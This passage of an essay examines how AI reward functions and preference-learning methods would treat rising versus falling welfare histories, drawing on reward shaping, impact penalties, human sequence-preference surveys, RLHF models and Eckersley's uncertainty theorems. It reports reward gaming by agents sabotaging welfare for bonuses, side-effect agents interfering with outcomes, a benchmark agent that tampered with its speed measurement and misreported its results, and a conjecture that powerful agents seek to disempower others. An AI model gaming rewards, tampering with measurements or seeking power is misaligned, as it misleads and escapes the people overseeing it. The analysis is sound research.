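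Dubey and colleagues, unlike Gershman, subtract the agent's estimate for the current action without adding its estimate for the next state, so the estimates don't cancel. An agent with the task reward at full weight, the expectation term at weight w, and no aspiration behaves, once its estimates have settled, like an ordinary agent with a discount factor of d/(1 + w). If d is 0.9 and w is 0.5, that discount factor is 0.6, and the falling history scores 11.72 while the rising one scores 7.88. Habituation makes this agent more impatient, which strengthens its preference for decline. Dubey and colleagues wanted to explain why habituation might help people learn. Their results support that explanation but give no reason to use habituation as a measure of progress.

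### Progress toward a finished task

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses progress rewards to train language models on long tasks in simulated households and science laboratories. For each task, a language model lists milestones with scores from 0 to 1. In one example, picking up a cup scores 0.25 and carrying it to the sink scores 0.40. A second model judges which milestone the agent has reached, and that milestone's score becomes the potential.

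The reward for each step contains the usual shaping term, with a discount factor of 0.99. But when Zhao and colleagues add up the rewards, they discount by an additional factor of 0.95 per step. The potentials therefore don't cancel completely, and the final state keeps its potential too. They do this so that training can distinguish between attempts that end equally well but get there differently.

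Their illustrations set the ordinary discount factor to 1 and leave out everything that is the same for each attempt. Over three steps, the score is then

0.05 × Φ₁ + 0.0475 × Φ₂ + 0.9025 × Φ₃

The first three rows below are their examples, using the 0.95 from their experiments. The other rows are the running example with welfare divided by 10, and a history that dips and recovers.

| Progress after each step | Score |
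|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.0000 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.9525 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.9025 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.7858 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.7558 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.2443 |

The formula is a position-weighted sum, and it favors progress that comes early and lasts. It ranks the rising history far above the falling one, but only because about 90 percent of the weight is on the last step. When two attempts end at the same level, a steady climb has no advantage. The attempt that starts at 0.8, slips to 0.5 and recovers scores higher than the one that climbs from 0.2, because it is further along after the first step. Someone who values an upward course for its own sake would rank those two attempts the other way.

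That preference seems sensible for finishing a task. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with training that rewards only the final outcome, using three language models in both environments. Success rates rose in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.1 percentage points, and the largest increase was from 66.4 to 74.7 percent. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the incomplete cancellation, because the two methods also differ in how they assign credit to individual steps, and Zhao and colleagues did not test other values of the 0.95 factor. A task also has an end point against which to measure progress, unlike the welfare of a population.

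### Keeping the bonus small

A weight below 1 prevents all three kinds of sabotage, provided the designer doesn't start measuring more often. If welfare rises by one unit in one period and stays the same in the others, the total rises by 1. The lost bonus or added penalty is at most k, g or l, which is less than 1, so the return always increases.

That still permits large sacrifices by early generations. Under the linear rule, a unit of welfare in the last period counts (1 + k)/(1 − k) times as much as a unit in the first. The ratio is about 1.2 when k is 0.1, 3 when k is 0.5, and 19 when k is 0.9. An agent with k at 0.9 would take 18 units from the first generation to give 1 to the last.

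A bonus for gains can also favor instability when g is well below 1. With g at 0.5, the history 2, 8, 2, 8 has a return of 26. A steady 6, 6, 6, 6 has a return of only 24, even though it contains 4 more units of welfare and nobody in it is at 2.

### Choosing a baseline the agent can't move

Under the linear rule, the agent gains from a bad first period only because the designer starts measuring change from that period. If the designer also counts the change from w₀, the level before the agent took over, the bonus is k(w₃ − w₀), and the first period gets its full weight whatever k is. With k at 1.5 and a starting level of 5, the history 2, 5, 8 now beats 0, 5, 8 by 19.5 to 17.5. Counting from w₀ doesn't help with the one-sided rules, because an agent can still lower welfare and restore it, or withhold a brief improvement, after the starting level is recorded.

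The designer could instead compare *every* period with the same fixed level. That stops the dips and the withholding, but it also makes the order of the periods irrelevant to the agent, since each period's reward then depends only on that period's welfare.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied baselines for a different purpose, to stop agents from doing needless damage during a task. They found that a penalty for moving away from the starting state can make an agent interfere with other people. In one of their simulations, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it, because eating it is irreversible. Comparing the world instead with what would have happened if the agent had never acted creates another problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt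 may put it back afterward, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its *latest* step. A loss penalty built on this comparison would penalize the agent only for losses that it caused. If a good period was going to end anyway, the agent would not be penalized when it ended, so it would have no reason to withhold that period. Some damage takes time to appear, so the comparison has to include the future effects of both acting and doing nothing. An agent could still exploit a bonus for gains by doing lasting damage and then collecting the bonus for repairing it.

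*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing isn't always a safe standard. It is an especially poor standard for anyone who shares Masny's concern about neglect, since an agent would receive no penalty for letting a language or a bridge decay.

An agent can also tamper with the later measurements, even when the baseline is secure. *InferenceBench* (2026) tests how much AI agents can speed up the software that runs language models, and scores them on improvement over a baseline. One agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, submitted a system that tampered with the speed measurement and reported producing 118 million tokens, or word fragments, per second. The test also required the system to answer questions nearly as accurately as before, and the system passed with 122 correct answers when the minimum was 121.6.

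### Ruling out outcomes that are worse for everyone

The designer could forbid the agent to choose an outcome if another available outcome would be better for everyone. But this rule would allow every example of sabotage so far. For example, the history 0, 5, 8 is worse than 2, 5, 8 for the first generation but no different for the others, so 2, 5, 8 is not better for everyone. To exclude such cases, the rule has to forbid any outcome that is worse for somebody and better for nobody than another available outcome.

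If people's dates are fixed, this stronger rule blocks all three kinds of sabotage at any weight, but it is easy to get around. With g at 1.5, the agent could still choose 8, 5, 8.01 over 8, 8, 8, because the third generation gains a hundredth of a unit. With a weight below 1, the agent already has no reason to make one period worse without benefiting anyone, so the rule matters only at weights where a trivial gain like this can defeat it.

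The rule is much more restrictive when the same people could live at different times. In Masny's Decline+, everyone is half a unit better off than in Improvement, but the linear bonus still ranks Improvement higher if k is above 0.125. If everyone in Decline+ were only a hundredth of a unit better off, a k above 0.0025 would be enough. For any positive k, the bonus can outweigh a small enough benefit to everyone. A designer who never wants the agent to choose an outcome that is worse for everyone can therefore let improvement decide between such histories only when each person is equally well off in both. Few real choices would move the same people from one century to another, so the agent would seldom face this conflict.

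## AI objectives learned from human judgements

Instead of writing a reward by hand, designers can show people pairs of behaviors, ask which is better, and train a program to give higher scores to the behaviors people prefer. An agent then learns to earn high scores. If most people prefer improvement to decline, an agent trained this way might share that preference. Whether it does depends on how people judge sequences and on what the training method assumes about their answers.

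### Wages, dinners and an unpleasant aunt

Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991), in *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*, asked museum visitors to choose between jobs that differed only in when the pay came. *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 2008) reports that 83 percent preferred a salary that rose gradually from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. With the falling salary, visitors could have saved some of the early pay and ended up with more money, but explaining this made little difference, according to *Negative Time Preference* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1991).

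The two salaries resemble the rising and falling histories, but they are amounts of money, not welfare, and they belong to one person. The preference for a rising income was also weaker when the money came from rent instead of wages. If an upward slope were good in itself, it should be just as good in rent, so part of its appeal probably has to do with work.

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, found the same tendency in smaller decisions. Most of the 95 Harvard students they surveyed preferred a fancy French dinner to a Greek one. Of those, 80 percent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. When the choice included a Greek dinner in the other month, 57 percent put the French dinner second. Fixed weights on dates cannot explain both majorities, because the first requires more weight on the earlier month and the second requires more on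 the later one.

In another survey, 48 museum visitors scheduled one weekend with friends and one with an irritating aunt who cooked badly. When the weekends were a week apart, 90 percent chose to see the aunt first, but only 52 percent did when one visit was now and the other was in six months. Loewenstein and Prelec think people want improvement mainly when events seem to belong to a single sequence. If so, we may learn little from these surveys about histories that last for centuries.

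A third survey tested separability. It asked 37 Yale students whether they would rather have a French dinner on the first or second of three weekends, and 84 percent chose the second. When both options also included a lobster dinner on the third weekend, 54 percent chose the first weekend for the French dinner. Under an additively separable rule, the lobster dinner would not have affected the choice, because it was the same in both options.

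Subtracting half of every drop doesn't explain this either. Loewenstein and Prelec repeated the survey with extra weekends at home between the good dinners. Every option then contained exactly one drop, from the French dinner to a meal at home, but the answers shifted in much the same way. People seemed to want their good dinners spread out.

Loewenstein and Prelec therefore proposed a formula with two additions to the total. After each period, we take the welfare that would have accumulated at an even pace and subtract what has actually accumulated. Call the result the gap. Then

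Value = total + β × (sum of the gaps) + σ × (sum of the gaps, ignoring minus signs)

A positive β means someone likes improvement, and a negative σ means they dislike unevenness. With three periods, the gaps sum to W₃ − W₁, so the β term is the linear bonus again and only the σ term is pattern-sensitive. The table uses β = 0.2 and σ = −0.3.

| History | Gaps | Improvement term | Unevenness term | Value |
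|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising: 2, 5, 8 | 3, 3, 0 | +1.2 | −1.8 | 14.4 |
| Level: 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Falling: 8, 5, 2 | −3, −3, 0 | −1.2 | −1.8 | 12 |

These values also reproduce the reversal in the dinner survey if the French dinner counts as 1 and the lobster as 2. The formula produces that reversal only when the dislike of unevenness outweighs the liking for improvement, and anyone with those preferences will rank the level history first. The answers that count most clearly against adding up welfare therefore give little support to the idea that a rising history is best.

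### When the question changes

Most of these studies offered people ready-made sequences, which draws attention to whether things get better or worse. Frederick and Loewenstein instead asked 100 people waiting for jury duty in Pittsburgh to distribute 30 movies, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. About 47 percent of the resulting sequences were roughly even, 26 percent improved and 27 percent declined.

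In another study, students considered an experiment with three tasks on successive days: a painful electric shock followed by a blood test, holding a hand in ice water, and counting how often the word "the" appeared in some paragraphs. In a group that chose between this order and its reverse, 73 percent wanted to start with the shock and end with the counting. But groups that named the smallest payment they would accept didn't ask for more when the counting came first. When 150 other students priced both orders, 65 percent gave the same figure for each.

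Many people thus choose improvement only when it requires no sacrifice. This fits a preference used only to break ties much better than it fits a large bonus for improvement.

Frederick and Loewenstein list three reasons why people might choose an improving sequence. They can look forward to the good part, enjoy the contrast with what came before, and may imagine the trend continuing. A defender of the total view can accept all three, because each makes the totals unequal.

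Duffy and Smith (2013), in *Preference for increasing wages*, tried to prevent people from imagining how a pay plan would continue after it ended. They told 105 students to assume they would be promoted or fired after six years, whichever plan they chose. Each question offered one level plan and five rising plans with the same total. On a scale from 1 for the level plan to 6 for the steepest, the average choice was 3.1 when the level plan paid $17,000 a year and 3.9 when it paid $97,000. Choosing at random would give an average of 3.5, so these averages are weak evidence that students valued improvement. The difference between low and high pay is more informative, though it seems to reflect what people can afford or expect from a job more than the value of progress.

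### Pain that tails off

Some of the best-known experiments on sequences involve memory. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In a separate trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for another half-minute while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

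Kahneman's explanation is the peak-end rule. People remember an episode roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, and its length hardly matters. The rising history peaks and ends at 8, so it scores 8, while the falling history peaks at 8 and ends at 2, so it scores 5. Adding a fourth period at 5 to the rising history raises its total from 15 to 20 but lowers its peak-end score to 6.5.

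This may describe memory well, but it would be a strange theory of value. If the volunteers wanted less pain, their memories misled them. A less unpleasant memory may itself be worth having, but that benefit belongs in the sum, and it would have to outweigh thirty seconds of real pain.

The wage and dinner surveys are less open to this objection because people were choosing among future events they had no memory of. Respondents could still make other mistakes, such as extending the trend or treating money as welfare.

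Lives that end well fall somewhere in between. In 2001, Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi had people rate descriptions of fictional lives. People rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly higher than the same life with five more years that were pleasant but less wonderful. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the actor who died at 24. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since each description was short, but the raters may have judged the average quality of the life and overlooked its length. Five pleasant years are much harder to dismiss than the few barely conscious last days in Fletcher's example, and most people living through them would presumably not agree that they should have died earlier.

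### Lay intuitions about population

Lucius Caviola and colleagues studied people's judgements about population ethics in nine experiments published in 2022. Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, so they did not share Narveson's neutrality about creating happy people. They also thought that a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good overall.

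Participants cared about both total and average welfare. They thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than everyone else and so raised the average, which is the average view's least attractive implication. When the researchers encouraged reflection, participants gave more weight to the total.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to build an objective from public opinion, because quick and considered answers would produce different objectives. It doesn't show that the total view is correct, because reflection can also lead people to adopt whichever rule is easiest to apply.

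### Turning choices into rewards

The usual method starts with short stretches of behavior, called segments. A person compares two segments of equal length, and a program assigns a reward to each step. The program adds up the rewards in each segment and converts the difference into a probability:

Probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(total for A − total for B))

If two options have equal total reward, the model gives each a 50 percent probability of being preferred. An option whose total is higher by 1 has a 73 percent probability, and one whose total is higher by 2 has an 88 percent probability. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual answers as probable as possible, and an agent then learns to maximize the learned reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes this model of human preferences as still the most common, partly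 because it is simple to use.

Suppose the two segments are the rising and falling histories, and the reward for a period depends only on welfare in that period. Both segments then have the same total reward, r(2) + r(5) + r(8), whatever the three rewards are. If 83 percent of people prefer the rising history, as in the wage study, the method still predicts that 50 percent will. It must treat the strong majority as random error, and collecting more answers would not change this.

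The results are worse when the totals differ slightly. Take someone who adds up welfare and subtracts half of every drop. They prefer 2, 5, 8 to 8, 5, 3, by 15 to 13.5. A summing model can explain that choice only if

r(2) + r(5) + r(8) > r(8) + r(5) + r(3)

which means that r(2) is greater than r(3). From a person who dislikes decline, the program has learned that a period at 2 is better than a period at 3. Other comparisons, such as 3, 3, 3 against 2, 2, 2, would pull the estimate the other way, and the program would settle on a compromise that described neither preference well.

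Letting the rewards depend on the date produces a different mistake. Suppose a unit of welfare counts as one unit of reward in the first period, and the program can multiply that reward by a fixed factor for each period of delay. To predict that 83 percent will choose the rising history, the factor must be about 1.12. The program then treats one unit of welfare fifty periods from now as worth about 350 units today. Nobody expressed that view; people preferred improvement over three periods, which the program wrongly represented as a preference for later dates.

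As with a reward written by hand, the remedy is to include last period's welfare in the state. Given enough varied comparisons, the program could then learn to penalize drops in welfare. But whoever collects the data must first suspect that the past matters.

Comparing segments of equal length also can't show where zero is. Subtracting 6 from every reward means that periods at 2, 5 and 8 earn −4, −1 and 2. Every three-period total falls by 18, so the predicted choices stay the same. But an agent with the original rewards would want a history to continue for another period at 5, while an agent with the new ones would rather it ended. This is the disagreement between the total view and a critical-level view, and these comparisons contain no information about which is right.

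### Judging by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people don't judge segments by summed reward alone. In one of their examples, a car speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the segment ends. In another, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher sum because only the second car has touched anything, but most people would still say that the second car did better.

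Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far the behavior falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

Regret = best possible total from the start − (reward collected + best possible total from the end)

To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. The participants then compared pairs of short routes. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

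Knox and colleagues scored how well each model predicted people's answers, with lower scores being better. Guessing scored 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 percent for the answer people actually gave. Regret is better, but neither model predicts individual answers very well. The researchers also used the answers to train agents. With plenty of data, both models produced agents that drove nearly perfectly, but the regret model succeeded more often when there was little data.

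*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but a program treats their judgements as if they were adding up rewards. The "reward" the program learns then measures how each action compares with the best alternative.

The regret model can explain a preference for the rising history without assuming that improvement has any value. Suppose both histories start from the same situation, and the best that can follow each is one more period at its final level. Both total 15, but the rising history can be followed by another 8 and the falling one by only 2. The model therefore predicts that nearly everyone will choose the rising history, even if they care only about total welfare. It formalizes the suspicion that people who see 2, 5, 8 are imagining a good fourth period.

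Knox and colleagues note that regret and summed reward give the same predictions for segments with the same start and a definite end. If both histories end after the third period, the regret model therefore again predicts a 50 percent chance of preferring either one. Neither model can represent the preference of someone who fully accepts that both histories are over and still prefers Masny's Improvement to Decline.

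Judging deliveries also differs from judging histories. Knox and colleagues told their participants what counted as success, so the experiment tested how people recognize good driving, not what they value. The regret model assumes that people can usually tell good decisions from bad ones. That is reasonable for driving a van on a small grid, but less reasonable for human history, because nobody knows the best course available to humanity.

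### The moral judgments of language models

Companies use the same technique to train chatbots. People compare responses, and the program learns a reward that predicts which response they will prefer. In the best-known cases, as Knox and colleagues point out, each response counts as a single step, so there is no sequence of rewards to add up. The reward estimates people's approval, not the total of anyone's welfare. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual aims of such training as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. An assistant trained this way is not a welfare maximizer, though its answers may favor some moral views over others.

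Marraffini and colleagues tested 15 language models with a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure utilitarian attitudes. Five of its statements concern impartial beneficence, such as whether it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could help others a great deal. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as whether innocent people must sometimes die so that more can live. Each model rated its agreement from 1 to 7, with six versions of the instructions and ten repetitions of each. These are some of the averages:

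| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Ten of the 15 models endorsed impartial beneficence significantly more than the public did, and most rejected instrumental harm more strongly. A consistent utilitarian would endorse both, so the typical model took the utilitarian view on helping others impartially but not on harming some people to benefit others. The larger models were closer to the public on beneficence, and two of them, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, endorsed it significantly less than the public did. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for current ones.

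The questionnaire also doesn't address the central question here, because neither set of statements concerns the order of good and bad periods or the size of a population. A model could strongly agree that people should give away spare money and still rank the rising and falling histories, or Parfit's A and Z, in any order.

### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

The methods described so far produce a single function that ranks every outcome. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have such a function. His examples include autonomous weapons and software that allocates doctors' time. Such software has to trade length of life against quality of life, even if no one describes it that way.

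Eckersley starts from the impossibility theorems in population ethics. In Parfit's Up Down Argument, for example, Alpha seems better than A, Y seems better than Alpha, and A seems better than Y. Any complete and transitive ranking must reject at least one of these judgments, and Eckersley thinks people agree too little about which to reject for a designer to settle the matter in code.

Learning from people doesn't avoid the problem, because they have the same conflicting intuitions. Suppose 80 percent of them make each of the three judgments. The scores that best fit their answers are equal for all three worlds, so the usual method would predict an even split in every comparison and, as with the rising and falling histories, record a firm opinion as indifference.

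Eckersley proposes making the uncertainty explicit, for example by letting the system treat some outcomes as incomparable. He proves that at least two judgments in such a cycle must then be uncertain. If only one were uncertain, the others would still form a chain, and transitivity would settle the uncertain one the wrong way.

Another way is to give each judgment a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one link in the cycle, so the chances of breaking the links must add up to at least 1. With n links, at least one judgment therefore has a chance of 1/n or more of being wrong. For the three worlds, the best a system can do is to give a third of its confidence to each of these rankings:

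1. Y, then Alpha, then A
2. Alpha, then A, then Y
3. A, then Y, then Alpha

Each of the original judgments is then two-thirds likely to be right.

The system still has to act, and Eckersley suggests it could choose the option most likely to be best if that option has a clear lead, and otherwise ask for human supervision. Here each world has a one-third chance of being best, so it would ask. He admits that none of the ways of acting under this kind of uncertainty is ideal.

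One reply is that the uncertainty can bring the cycle back. If the system compares the worlds two at a time and picks the one more likely to be better, it will exchange A for Alpha, Alpha for Y, and Y for A, with two-to-one confidence at every step. Asking a supervisor may not help, since the supervisor's intuitions created the cycle.

The system could avoid going in circles by averaging the scores that different theories give, weighted by how likely each theory is to be right. But a weighted average is again a single fixed function, and it may lead back to the repugnant conclusion. Even if the system gives the total view a weight of 10 percent and the average view 90 percent, the two trillion drab lives in Z score higher than the ten billion excellent lives in A, because the totals are so much larger than the averages. Eckersley rejects fixed exchange rates between theories for this reason.

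Philosophers such as Huemer would reply that we should accept the repugnant conclusion, in which case the theorems don't rule out a fixed objective. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that answer into a machine while people disagree so much. Even someone convinced by Huemer's arguments could reasonably agree, since being probably right about population ethics doesn't give anyone the authority to impose their view. But this is an argument about legitimacy and caution, and it would apply to any disputed moral question, with or without an impossibility theorem.

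Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. An uncertain agent might tolerate people who disagree with it, as he hopes, but it might instead seek control to keep every option open until it settles on an objective.

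Uncertainty is easier to handle when it concerns the order of periods. There is no cycle of judgements that gives a reason to doubt that the rising history is better than the falling one, and the totals are equal, so neither theory can dominate a weighted average. Suppose an agent gives 90 percent of its confidence to the total view and 10 percent to the rule that subtracts half of every drop, and weights their scores accordingly. The rising history stays at 15 and the falling history scores 14.7. The agent prefers the rising history, but would give up less than 0.3 units of total welfare to get it.
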